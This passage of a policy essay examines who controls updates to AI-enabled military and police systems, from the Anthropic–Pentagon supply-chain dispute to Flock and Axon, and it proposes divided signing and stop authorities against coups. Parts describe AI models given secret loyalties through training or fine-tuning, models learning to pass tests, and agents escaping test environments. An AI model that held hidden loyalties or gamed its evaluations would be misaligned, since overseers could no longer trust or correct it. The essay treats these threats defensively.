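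Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Before an operation, a commander does need to know which uses a supplier will permit, but this is mainly an argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin left the department free to do.

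### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that law. In April the court refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Department of War "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

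On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had "ample support" for treating the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

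The two courts applied different definitions. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court and thinks the ruling will create uncertainty for contractors.

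Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. In her view, the majority's definition makes a contractor certainly a manipulator, not merely a risk, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

At the May hearing, Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the department would still be worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Axios also quotes a remark that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". This rapid change is the main difficulty with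 relying on Ramasamy's static model. The department could protect itself from a bad update by keeping the version it has already approved, but that version would soon be outdated. If it wants newer models, it has to trust whoever trains them or find a much better way to test them.

Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if it has no technical access to the deployed product. A supplier with more technical control may still be acceptable if the department agrees with its terms. For example, the department signed an agreement that leaves OpenAI in charge of updating the classifiers around its models, which is more direct control than Ramasamy says Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

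### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

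The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is limited evidence for a forecast. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law despite Lin's ruling.

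### Department rules on changes

The department's own rules on software changes depend on what the software does. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets. Once such a weapon has passed operational testing, any later change must also go through verification and testing. Testers first run regression tests to check that critical safety features still work, and then examine any new or altered operating states. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those of the approved version.

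That would cover an armed drone that chose its own targets. It would probably not cover a language model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to an officer, even though a bad update to that model could also lead to a mistaken strike. The word "substantially" is also open to dispute, because retraining a drone's vision model can change every one of the model's weights while the drone's software, mission and list of targets stay the same.

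The January 2026 strategy memorandum, by contrast, sets a 30-day target for new models and contains the "any lawful use" requirement that Anthropic refused. The department therefore wants new versions faster and wants suppliers to give up control over how it uses them. If evaluators have less time to check each version, the department depends more on the supplier's good faith.

Standing authorisation also saves time, because a team can release changes without seeking approval for each one. Traditionally, an official reviews a system's security and grants it an authority to operate, and major changes can require another review. Under a continuous authority to operate, which a department memo set out in 2022, the official instead approves the team's development process, monitoring and defences.

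Standing authorisation is sensible for ordinary software, since waiting months to repair a known flaw is dangerous. But it also covers changes made by an intruder in the approved build process, much as SolarWinds' signature covered the code its attackers inserted. Ramasamy describes a separate approval for each new Claude model, so standing authorisation does not seem to extend to the weights, though it may well apply to the software around them.

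### Maven and shared delivery software

Much of the software around a military model comes from an integrator. The data company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other information on one screen and helps staff find and choose targets. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on Palantir's platform. According to press reports, Maven was running Claude in early 2026.

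An officer who uses Claude this way depends on at least four organisations. Anthropic trains the model, Amazon runs the servers, Palantir supplies the application and the department approves the system. Palantir could change the instructions its application sends to Claude, or the documents Claude receives, without altering the weights, so a hash check on the model would not reveal either change.

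Palantir distributes its own software with a product called Apollo. A central hub tracks which version runs in each place, and operators set rules for when and how to upgrade. Apollo can stage rollouts through release channels and recall a faulty release. It works across commercial clouds, classified networks and computers on vehicles. Palantir also sells Apollo to other companies, and through a programme called FedStart it runs other firms' products inside its own government-approved environment. Anthropic joined FedStart in 2025 for unclassified work.

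Palantir is in a position similar to Halden's because rival suppliers can reach government customers through its delivery software. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so Palantir also supplies command software to several countries' forces. Its public product descriptions do not specify how many approvals a change to Maven needs on a classified network, or whether a customer can refuse the change.

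### Replacing Claude

Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic repeated the offer in its public statement in February, promising to avoid disruption to military operations. Hegseth allowed six months for the transition, and in early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

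How long the replacement took is unclear. Lin's order, issued about a week before the deadline, gives no completion date. The Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but the government argued in Lin's court that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin's injunction of 26 March had restored the earlier situation under one law while the designation under the other stayed in force, which may explain some of the confusion. Lin's order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

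Even the planned 180 days is six times the 30 days in which the department wants to receive new models. An update from the same supplier fits into existing software, but a different supplier's model may need new security approval, and staff have to rewrite prompts and repeat tests because it will answer differently. Trade associations told Lin that some contractors would have to re-engineer products they sell to the government. Cosmic's switch away from Fable 5 in June was much easier, but its customers stayed with Anthropic and were not working on classified networks.

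Replacing Claude changes who trains the model but may not change who delivers it. If OpenAI's models and others reach the same users through Palantir's software and the same few clouds, the department has reduced its dependence on Anthropic but still depends on everyone else in the pipeline. Public documents do not show which successor runs on which classified cloud, or which integrator delivers it. To check for a shared point of control, an auditor would need a list of everyone who can change each part of the system, as well as the model's name.

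Claude may also affect military systems that do not run it. The government told Lin's court that its § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor can read and test that code before release, which is easier than examining a model's weights. But if the department really believed that Anthropic might poison Claude, code written by Claude would be another way for sabotage to reach the department's systems.

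## Central updates in police technology

The US Department of War tests each new version of Claude and can refuse to install it. A town police force with a few dozen officers lacks the staff and bargaining power to do the same. Police in the United States answer to thousands of cities, counties and states, but many forces buy cameras, weapons and software from the same few companies. Contracts, release notes, audits and press investigations show a good deal about how those companies change their products after the sale.

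### Flock's national search network

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that record the licence plates and other features of passing vehicles. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search and share the data. The campaign site Ban the Cams puts the number of agencies at 7,000 in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (2025), citing an investigation by the American Civil Liberties Union. Each agency owns its data and chooses whom to share it with. But Flock hosts the search service, so it controls which searches and sharing arrangements are possible.

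Flock used this control several times in 2025. In March it disabled its national lookup function, which lets police search across state lines, for every agency in California. In June it stopped agencies in other states from setting up new sharing arrangements with Californian agencies. 404 Media reported that Flock had also stopped agencies across the country from searching cameras in Illinois and Virginia. The news site had earlier found local police running searches for the immigration agency ICE, and a Texas officer searching nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Several states ban such sharing. A police chief in Ohio would have lost access to cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia even though Ohio's law had not changed.

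Flock Safety (2026) listed the California changes in an e-mail to agencies in the state and acknowledged that some of those agencies had previously shared data out of state. It said that nobody, including Flock, could now restore such sharing. That may be true of the current software, but a company that removed a function in one release could presumably put it back in another.

In August 2025, Flock also halted pilot projects with federal agencies and stopped federal users from running statewide or national searches, Denver7 reports. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that some of the company's public statements about its federal work had been inaccurate.

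In June 2025, at the request of an Illinois official, Flock Safety began rejecting searches containing words such as "abortion" or "immigration". The ACLU says this failed because officers could easily get around the requirement to state a purpose. Flock says the filter protects only the camera networks where it is switched on.

In August 2026 Flock made several optional safeguards compulsory. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced that every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for abnormal searches, by the end of the year. Just over a third had adopted it voluntarily. Officers will also have to enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies. Flock has cut the default data retention period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers may keep their current period.

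Flock will also automatically suspend an officer's access if their searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator reviews the case. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company declined to share the criteria that Audit Assistance uses, because they would help bad actors avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but secrecy makes it harder for an agency to predict whom the system will lock out. If Flock accidentally set the criteria too strictly, it could suspend investigators' access in thousands of agencies at once, and each agency would have to restore access for its own investigators.

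The case for monitoring is strong. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees accused of misusing Flock's cameras after the company's voluntary audit function alerted it. Critics want outside control instead. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, told Rankin and Lauer that searches should require a judge's warrant.

The camera's recognition models change more often than any of these rules. Langley writes that Flock retrains them weekly as plate designs change, and that people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts. That figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported. An agency that wanted to test each model for a month would always be about four versions behind.

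An agency that objects to a compulsory change can leave. A tracker run by DeFlock, a group opposed to the cameras, lists more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. If Flock serves about 7,000 agencies, the number listed is equal to less than one per cent of that total.

### Axon's cameras, weapons and report-writing AI

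Axon sells body cameras, TASER energy weapons and Axon Evidence, an online service where police store recordings. It also sells Draft One, an AI service that drafts police reports. An agency has more say over some of these products than others.

| Product | How a new version arrives | What an agency can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Axon Evidence | Axon changes its own servers, region by region | Use the old version until Axon removes it |
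| Draft One | Axon changes its hosted service | Review each draft, or stop using the service |
| Body cameras | Early-access devices get the firmware first, and the rest follow over several weeks | Enrol some cameras early to look for problems |
| TASER 10 | The dock updates the firmware and charges the battery | Delay docking until the battery runs low |
| Interview-room recorder | The agency's own staff install it | Choose the date, but risk losing technical support |

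Axon launched a redesigned Evidence service in December 2025 and let users switch back to the old one. In its July release notes, Axon (2026) announced that it would remove that option on 31 July. Agencies had about eight months to adapt but could not keep the old version.

Axon releases body-camera firmware in stages. In its October 2025 notes, Axon (2025) scheduled two versions, with three to four weeks between the first devices and general release. An agency with early-access cameras can look for faults during that time, but the notes do not describe a way for it to stop the release.

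A firmware update can also add a new AI model. In its notes for the end of 2025, Axon (2025) described firmware that gives patrol-car cameras a model for recognising which state issued a licence plate. The model is on by default. An agency can turn it off, but Axon advises doing so only if there are problems and after consulting Axon's support staff. The setting applies to all of the agency's cars at once.

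Refusing updates to the weapon is harder. Axon's *TASER 10 User Manual* tells officers to dock the battery before using the weapon and wait for it to charge and the firmware to update. If an agency kept its batteries out of the docks to avoid an update, its weapons would soon lose power. Agencies also have good reasons to accept such updates, since firmware released in December 2025 fixed a fault that woke the weapon unintentionally in certain holsters. The same release also let agencies turn off the weapon's wireless signals, which can start nearby cameras recording.

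Postponing an update can be risky even when the agency controls the date. One version of the interview-room software could show that it was recording when it was not, so an agency that delayed the repair might have lost a suspect's statement. An update can also prevent later updates from installing automatically. This happened with version 1.32.4 of View XL, a program that works with Axon's cameras. Agencies had to install the repair themselves, and in July 2026, more than six months after announcing the problem, Axon was still planning reminders for people who had not done so.

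Axon's standard contract, the *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), allows the company to change the design or features of any device or service without notifying the customer, though in practice it publishes long release notes. Axon promises to cover claims that its products infringe someone else's intellectual property, but only if the customer was using the latest software. It may suspend access as soon as it gives notice, for reasons that include unpaid fees and a security risk.

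Under the same contract, an agency may not reverse-engineer the software. It also may not use the products to monitor their own performance unless the contract authorises this. But the section on AI requires customers to watch for errors in the output. Suppose an agency tested whether the model had changed by giving Draft One the same ten recordings every month and comparing the reports. The restriction on monitoring seems to forbid this test, but the AI section could be read as requiring something like it.

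Axon can retain some control over software that runs on an agency's own computers. If a customer ends its support contract for the on-site version of Investigate, a program for working with video files, some features stop working. The others keep working, so this is a mild form of latent disablement.

Agencies can negotiate changes to Axon's standard contract. In February 2026, Fort Bend County, Texas, accepted the company's agreement only with the changes set out in the county's *Addendum to Axon Enterprise Inc.'s Agreement* (2026). An agency's rights may therefore depend on how good its lawyers are.

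### One threshold for British face searches

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office, the interior ministry, trained operators in all police forces use this search. National Physical Laboratory (2025), the British measurement institute's report on its tests of the software, describes two settings. One limits how many matches the search returns, and the other sets how similar two faces must be for a custody photo to appear.

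Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to trace changes to the threshold. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the laboratory's tests that the search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the order was reversed the following month.

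Three quarters of the searches that would have produced a possible match at the old threshold produced none at the new one. A higher threshold removes wrong matches as well as right ones, so police did not necessarily lose three quarters of their correct identifications. To weigh the correct matches lost against the wrong ones avoided, the chiefs needed to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and the published figures do not include that number.

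Scottish figures suggest that the loss of useful leads may have been small. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the same database by Police Scotland, or about 1.5%. The 56% figure measures something different, because it includes every search that returned a possible match, however poor. But if searches elsewhere in Britain were similarly unproductive, most of the lost leads probably pointed to people who had nothing to do with the crime.

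In this case the police, not the supplier, controlled the setting. The reports describe a single threshold for all forces, and the forces got the old one restored by lobbying together. A force that preferred the stricter setting would have had to ignore the weaker matches on its own. The Home Office and the chiefs' council have refused to disclose the current threshold. The laboratory found that, at some settings, the search produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

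The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs, despite regular contact with them and the Home Office. Elected police and crime commissioners also criticised the lack of safeguards (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

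The Home Office had updated the search algorithm earlier, in 2021, without removing the bias. Its tests the next year, when police were already using the new version, found seven times as many correct matches but also more false matches for women than for men. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias, and planned to start using it in 2026.

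### DJI's no-fly zones

A supplier's update can also affect police who do not use its product. In 2015 the drone maker DJI announced a "mandatory" update that would prevent its drones from entering restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015). The update gave police and airports some protection from careless pilots without requiring them to do anything.

DJI removed that protection in the United States in January 2025. DJI (2025) said its apps would show the former no-fly zones as "enhanced warning zones", based on official aviation data. The pilot gets a warning and decides whether to fly on. DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the operator, and that authorities can now enforce the rules using Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight. It had already made the same change in several European countries.

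DJI publicly announced that it would stop preventing drone flights in no-fly zones, but police could not veto the change. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the change came in an app update that pilots could download. A cautious pilot might have kept the old version for a while, but a police force guarding a stadium could not make everyone else do the same. In Ukraine, Russian programmers had to write their own firmware to remove DJI's restrictions, whereas DJI itself gave American pilots a similar freedom.

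### Police and military buyers

There are far more police forces than armies, and most are small. *Purchasing Contract with Axon Enterprises for Body Worn and Vehicle Cameras* (Mason, 2025) describes how police in Tumwater, Washington, chose their cameras. Staff evaluated three systems over several months and picked Axon's. The chief then recommended buying through a contract the state had already negotiated. Using an existing contract saves a small force a lot of work, but it also makes it easier for many forces to end up with the same supplier. An evaluation before purchase cannot cover later software versions. Many of these arrive through hosted services, so a force cannot refuse them the way the Department of War can refuse a new version of Claude.

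The US military has formal rules for testing some changes, including changes to weapons that select their own targets, but police have no equally uniform rules. Although more than a dozen states have laws on police technologies such as drones, facial recognition and plate readers, Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that there is no consistent national framework. The British tests show that police systems can get careful independent scrutiny when a national government pays for it, though police forces may not welcome the results.

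The public can find out more about police systems than about military ones, because councils publish contracts and residents can request search records. These sources rarely cover the steps before a release. Axon's release notes give version numbers and dates, but not who holds the signing keys or how many people must approve new TASER firmware. The search records may also become less informative. Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, published on a site that campaigns against Flock's cameras, quotes an e-mail in which Flock suggested that agencies temporarily turn off national sharing, after such records had exposed their searches. The company said it was working on "redaction capabilities".

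## The case for separate update authorities

In the invented case, the police and the army answer to different ministers, so a general planning a coup would have to worry about what the police might do. But Halden can update both forces' drones, so a general who had won over Halden might not have to worry about the police. The argument for separate update authorities starts from this possibility and combines good evidence about past coups with forecasts about forces that do not exist yet.

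### How a shared update authority could unite rival forces

The argument has four steps:

1. Rival armed forces can defeat a coup if the plotters cannot control all of them.
2. As machines take over the work of soldiers and police officers, what a force does depends more on its software and less on what its members are willing to do.
3. Whoever can update the machines of every force can make them all obey, or use some and keep the rest on the ground.
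4. A shared update authority can therefore unite forces that are separate on paper.

The claim about rival forces has the best support. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can cause resentment in the armed forces and that it makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

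These findings suggest that separate signing keys alone are not enough to protect a country from a coup. Drones have no stake in who governs, so an automated force resists a coup only if the people who control its software do. A second update authority therefore helps only if the people who run it have their own reasons to refuse to take part.

Software may eventually decide what forces do, but people still fly most drones and can disobey orders. Even now, soldiers who oppose a coup would be much weaker if their drones and radios stopped working, and plotters have sometimes needed very few troops. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because nobody else intervened in time.

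### Forethought's report and the replies to it

Those two examples come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. A leader could use such systems to build an army that obeys only one person, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to hack everyone else's AI.

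The report's third danger is secret loyalty. Suppose an AI company's own AI systems do most of its research. Its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successor, until one of these generations helped build military robots. Testing the robots at purchase might come too late, since the compromised systems would have worked hard to make them pass. Buying from rival contractors might not help either, because they might all use the leading company's AI to design their products.

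Forethought therefore recommends using several suppliers of autonomous weapons, so that one supplier's betrayal would not be enough for a coup. It also recommends using AI from several projects in the design work and limiting how many autonomous weapons any one person can command. Each officer could control a small group, or orders to large groups could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

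Forethought mentions updates only briefly. It notes that fine-tuning, a short period of further training, could remove a widely used model's safeguards or give it a secret loyalty. It suggests logging all fine-tuning and testing the model afterwards, but warns that the fine-tuning might teach the model to pass the tests.

The recommendations on suppliers and command need to cover updates too. An army that buys drones from two makers has followed the advice about suppliers, but if both makers deliver their software through Halden, Halden can still change both fleets. A program may let each officer command at most 20 drones, but anyone who can update that program can raise that limit to 20,000, so the limit on updates has to be at least as strict as the limit on command.

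After the US government's dispute with Anthropic, Forethought returned to the subject in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The paper points out that only a departmental directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the department could rescind it at any time. It suggests rules to make such weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, including geofencing, which restricts where a weapon can operate. It also concedes that some rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it loses to a foreign rival. A geofence is software too, so a law requiring one would need to specify who may change it.

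In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) doubts that automation would free a ruler from depending on unreliable people. He summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, in which they argue that rulers would come to depend on the few engineers who maintain and retrain the systems. The engineers could delay warnings or make a recognition system fail while a challenger advanced, and the ruler could not judge their work well enough to notice. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who installed and overthrew Roman emperors.

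If they are right, capturing Halden's owners would not be enough to stage a coup, since the plotters would also need its engineers. That makes a coup by one person harder, but it gives a lot of power to a small, unelected group. The engineers would also be a weaker check if AI took over their work. Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who expects AI systems to run themselves soon.

Many governments will have to rent their AI from abroad, so foreigners will run the systems that guard them. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. Rulers have hired foreign guards for centuries, as the Byzantine emperors did with the Varangian Guard. Foreign engineers may have little interest in local plots, but their employer has to obey its own government, as Anthropic did when it shut down two models in June 2026.

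### Four ways to divide approval

Suppose Halden keeps writing and building the software, but the drones accept a new version only if the bodies the country has chosen sign it. The country could choose them in at least four ways.

| | One ministry signs for both forces | Army and police sign separately | Ministry and an outside co-signer | Ministry signs, units may delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
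| Captured head of government | No obstacle | Weak if the same leader appoints both | Strong while the co-signer is free to refuse | Depends on local commanders |
| Disloyal vendor | One inspection | Two inspections, probably of the same code | A second inspection, useful only with access to the training data | Delay may expose crude changes |
| Foreign intruder with one stolen key | Can alter both fleets | Can alter one fleet | Can alter neither | Can alter any unit that accepts the update |
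| Urgent security fix | Fastest | Two sets of tests | Waits for the co-signer | Fast for some units, very late for others |

The legislature or a court would appoint the outside co-signer. In all four arrangements, the result depends heavily on how independent the signatories are and what they can inspect.

#### A captured head of government

In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol briefly imposed martial law. Newsday reports that hours beforehand he summoned the national and Seoul police chiefs to a safe house, where they discussed the plan with his defence minister. According to the Associated Press's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025), the national chief sent hundreds of officers to support martial law and tried to block lawmakers from reaching parliament. Several military commanders refused orders, which Forethought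 thinks probably prevented something worse.

South Korea's army and police were separate organisations, but the president could summon the leaders of both. If each had held its own signing key, he could have demanded both signatures at the same meeting. Separate army and police authorities protect better against a rogue general than against the person who appoints the people in charge of both.

A co-signer who does not owe their job to the head of government is a better safeguard, but the police could still arrest or coerce them. To reduce that risk, several people could each keep part of the co-signer's key outside government buildings, or even abroad. The drones should also reject any update that lacks the co-signer's signature, so that arresting the co-signer is not enough to get an update installed. A mandatory two-day wait before installation would outlast a crisis as short as South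 Korea's and give a coerced co-signer time to raise the alarm.

These measures work less well against a leader who plans ahead. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass through the normal process a year before anyone exploits that loyalty. The government also has the drones in its own hangars, where technicians could replace the stored keys or the whole flight computer. This would take time and many helpers, so the co-signer makes a secret change much harder but not impossible.

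Letting each unit refuse an update preserves the kind of choice the South Korean commanders had. This is consistent with De Bruin's finding that coups fail because some soldiers decide to resist. But a disloyal colonel could use the same right to reject an update that confined the unit's drones to their base. One compromise would let units delay any change but require them to accept it after a fixed period if the outside co-signer had also approved it.

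#### A disloyal vendor

Dividing approval between the army and the police gives little protection against Halden itself, their common supplier, if both receive the same file. A hidden loyalty that gets past the army's testers will probably get past the police's, and a small police authority may copy the army's decision.

The outside co-signer has the same problem if it receives only the finished model. Questioning a model rarely exposes a secret loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger regard monitoring the training data as a primary defence. Forethought would also give auditors the training code and its detailed history of changes, since creating a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual code. A judge's appointee with two assistants and no right to see any of this would be approving updates without being able to check them properly. The law that creates the post should therefore give the appointee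 technical staff and access to Halden's records.

Different suppliers for the two fleets would help more, provided the suppliers also used different delivery services and different AI models to write their code. Forethought also points out that systems from separate projects could monitor each other. But a second supplier means separate training, parts and security repairs. A country that cannot afford two complete systems could start with separate versions of the small program that accepts updates and enforces flight limits, while the forces keep sharing maps.

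#### A foreign intruder

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of its weapons as well as disable it. If one ministry signs updates for two forces, a thief needs only one key to take control of both fleets. Separate authorities limit the thief to one fleet, unless their signing devices share a flaw.

The co-signer's office might be less well guarded than the ministry, but its key alone would not let an intruder change anything. An intruder who destroyed the key could still block updates until the office replaced it. None of the four arrangements would stop an intruder in Halden's build system unless a signatory rebuilt the ordinary software independently.

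#### An urgent security fix

A single ministry works best when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because it can test the fix once and sign it the same day. Two authorities have to do the work twice, and an outside co-signer needs qualified people on duty at night. Units that refuse the fix stay vulnerable, and an intruder could use their equipment to reach networks they share with everyone else.

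Some of this delay is avoidable. The ministry could be allowed to repair radio and network software without the co-signer's signature, as long as the co-signer reviews the repair within 72 hours. Changes to model weights, detection thresholds, flight limits and the stored keys would always need both signatures. Since attackers usually get in through software connected to a network, this exception would probably cover most emergencies. The exception is safe only if the hardware keeps these components apart, as the US Air Force requires for nuclear weapons. Otherwise a leader could hide a new flight limit in an urgent radio repair.

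Deadlock is harder to solve. A co-signer appointed from an opposition party might hold up every update to win a budget concession. The law could require the co-signer to give written reasons by a deadline, after which a deputy from another institution would decide. Automatic approval after the deadline would also end the deadlock, but a leader could then get an update approved by detaining the co-signer until the deadline passed.

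Forces that approve updates on their own schedules will also drift apart. If k versions are in use and any two drones may have to work together, the number of combinations to test, including pairs of the same version, is

k(k + 1)/2

Two versions give 3 combinations, four give 10 and eight give 36. The country could allow only the two newest versions in joint operations, which would keep testing manageable but would limit how long a unit can refuse an update. Counterbalancing with human forces has a similar drawback. De Bruin told Hamilton College that it can make a military less effective.

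#### Combining the arrangements

In a country with independent courts and a working legislature, the strongest choice is probably to combine two of these arrangements. The army and the police would each approve their own updates, and an outside co-signer would also have to approve changes to weights, thresholds, limits and keys. Anyone who wanted to alter the critical software of both fleets would then need the cooperation of three offices, or of a supplier able to deceive all three. In a country whose president controls parliament and the courts, the co-signer would add little, and the right of individual units to refuse updates would be more valuable.

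Including the co-signer in the contract for new drones would probably provoke less opposition than taking keys away from a force that already had them. De Bruin's warning about new security forces concerns armed rivals, and a signing office has no troops, but an army that had to give up control of its own software might feel some of the same resentment.

### Permission to disable

The four arrangements control what the drones install, but Halden could still ground them by suspending an account or letting a certificate expire, and grounding them might be all a plotter needs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks into many military AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Forethought adds that a head of state who could not take control of the systems might still be able to stop them from intervening.

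Permission to disable machines needs different rules from permission to alter them. Most alterations can wait a day for another signature, but a dangerous machine may have to be stopped within seconds. Making machines easier to stop also increases the risk that someone will abuse that permission.

The safety argument for a fast stop is very strong. If a faulty model on a hundred armed drones begins to mistake ambulances for military trucks, people could die before a court's appointee responds. Delay could also be deadly if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI could overthrow a government by military force, but he considers poorly controlled military AI a large and present danger. He also takes seriously the cases in which AI agents have escaped their test environments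 and hacked companies.

Despite its fear of coups, Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control. The switch would be hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving correctly. This is sensible, since a model that has gone wrong may also fail to stop when instructed.

The remaining disagreement is over who should control the switch. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the US government should, and that it must be able to stop critical AI, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue essential operations if its relationship with the vendor breaks down. The sudden limits on Ukraine's satellite connections in October 2026 show why a military customer would want this. But a government that alone controls the switch can also ground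 any force that resists an illegal order, so moving the switch from Halden to the ministry would protect the army from Halden but not from a captured head of government.

### A stop that cannot change behaviour

A country could instead give several bodies the power to stop its drones, but not to control them in any other way. Each drone would have a small program on a separate chip that accepted only one kind of signed message, naming a software version and an expiry time. The message would trigger a fixed routine, such as flying home and landing. The ministry, the legislature's appointee and a court could each send it, and operators could always stop the drones they were flying.

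The message should not contain code, coordinates or a list of individual drones. If it could include a location, a minister could stop every drone that approached a certain district, which would amount to a secret no-fly zone. Changing the stop program should require approval from all three bodies. Otherwise, whoever controlled ordinary updates could quietly remove it.

A stop order is much less useful to a plotter if it must name a software version instead of a unit. A president who grounded the army's drones would also ground those of the presidential guard if they ran the same version. The president could get around this by giving the guard its own version, which is another reason to limit the number of versions in use. The rule also offers little protection if the president has plenty of loyal human troops.

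A time limit would reduce the danger further. One body could stop a version for six hours, but a second would have to agree to any extension. The first body could not send another stop message for a week without the same agreement. Six hours is enough for engineers to confirm many serious faults and begin restoring an earlier version, but it may also be enough for a coup. The other two bodies could be allowed to cancel a stop early, though this might send faulty drones back into the air.

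Three bodies also have three keys to protect. A foreign enemy who stole any one key could ground every drone running a given version on the morning of an attack. Requiring two bodies to agree before grounding a version would make this less likely but slow the response to a real malfunction.

The number of bodies needed to stop a system should depend on what the system does. One should be enough to stop armed drones that choose their own targets, because faulty ones could kill people within minutes. For unarmed reconnaissance drones and military communications, a wrongful stop may do more harm than a short delay in stopping a faulty system, so requiring two bodies to agree is safer.
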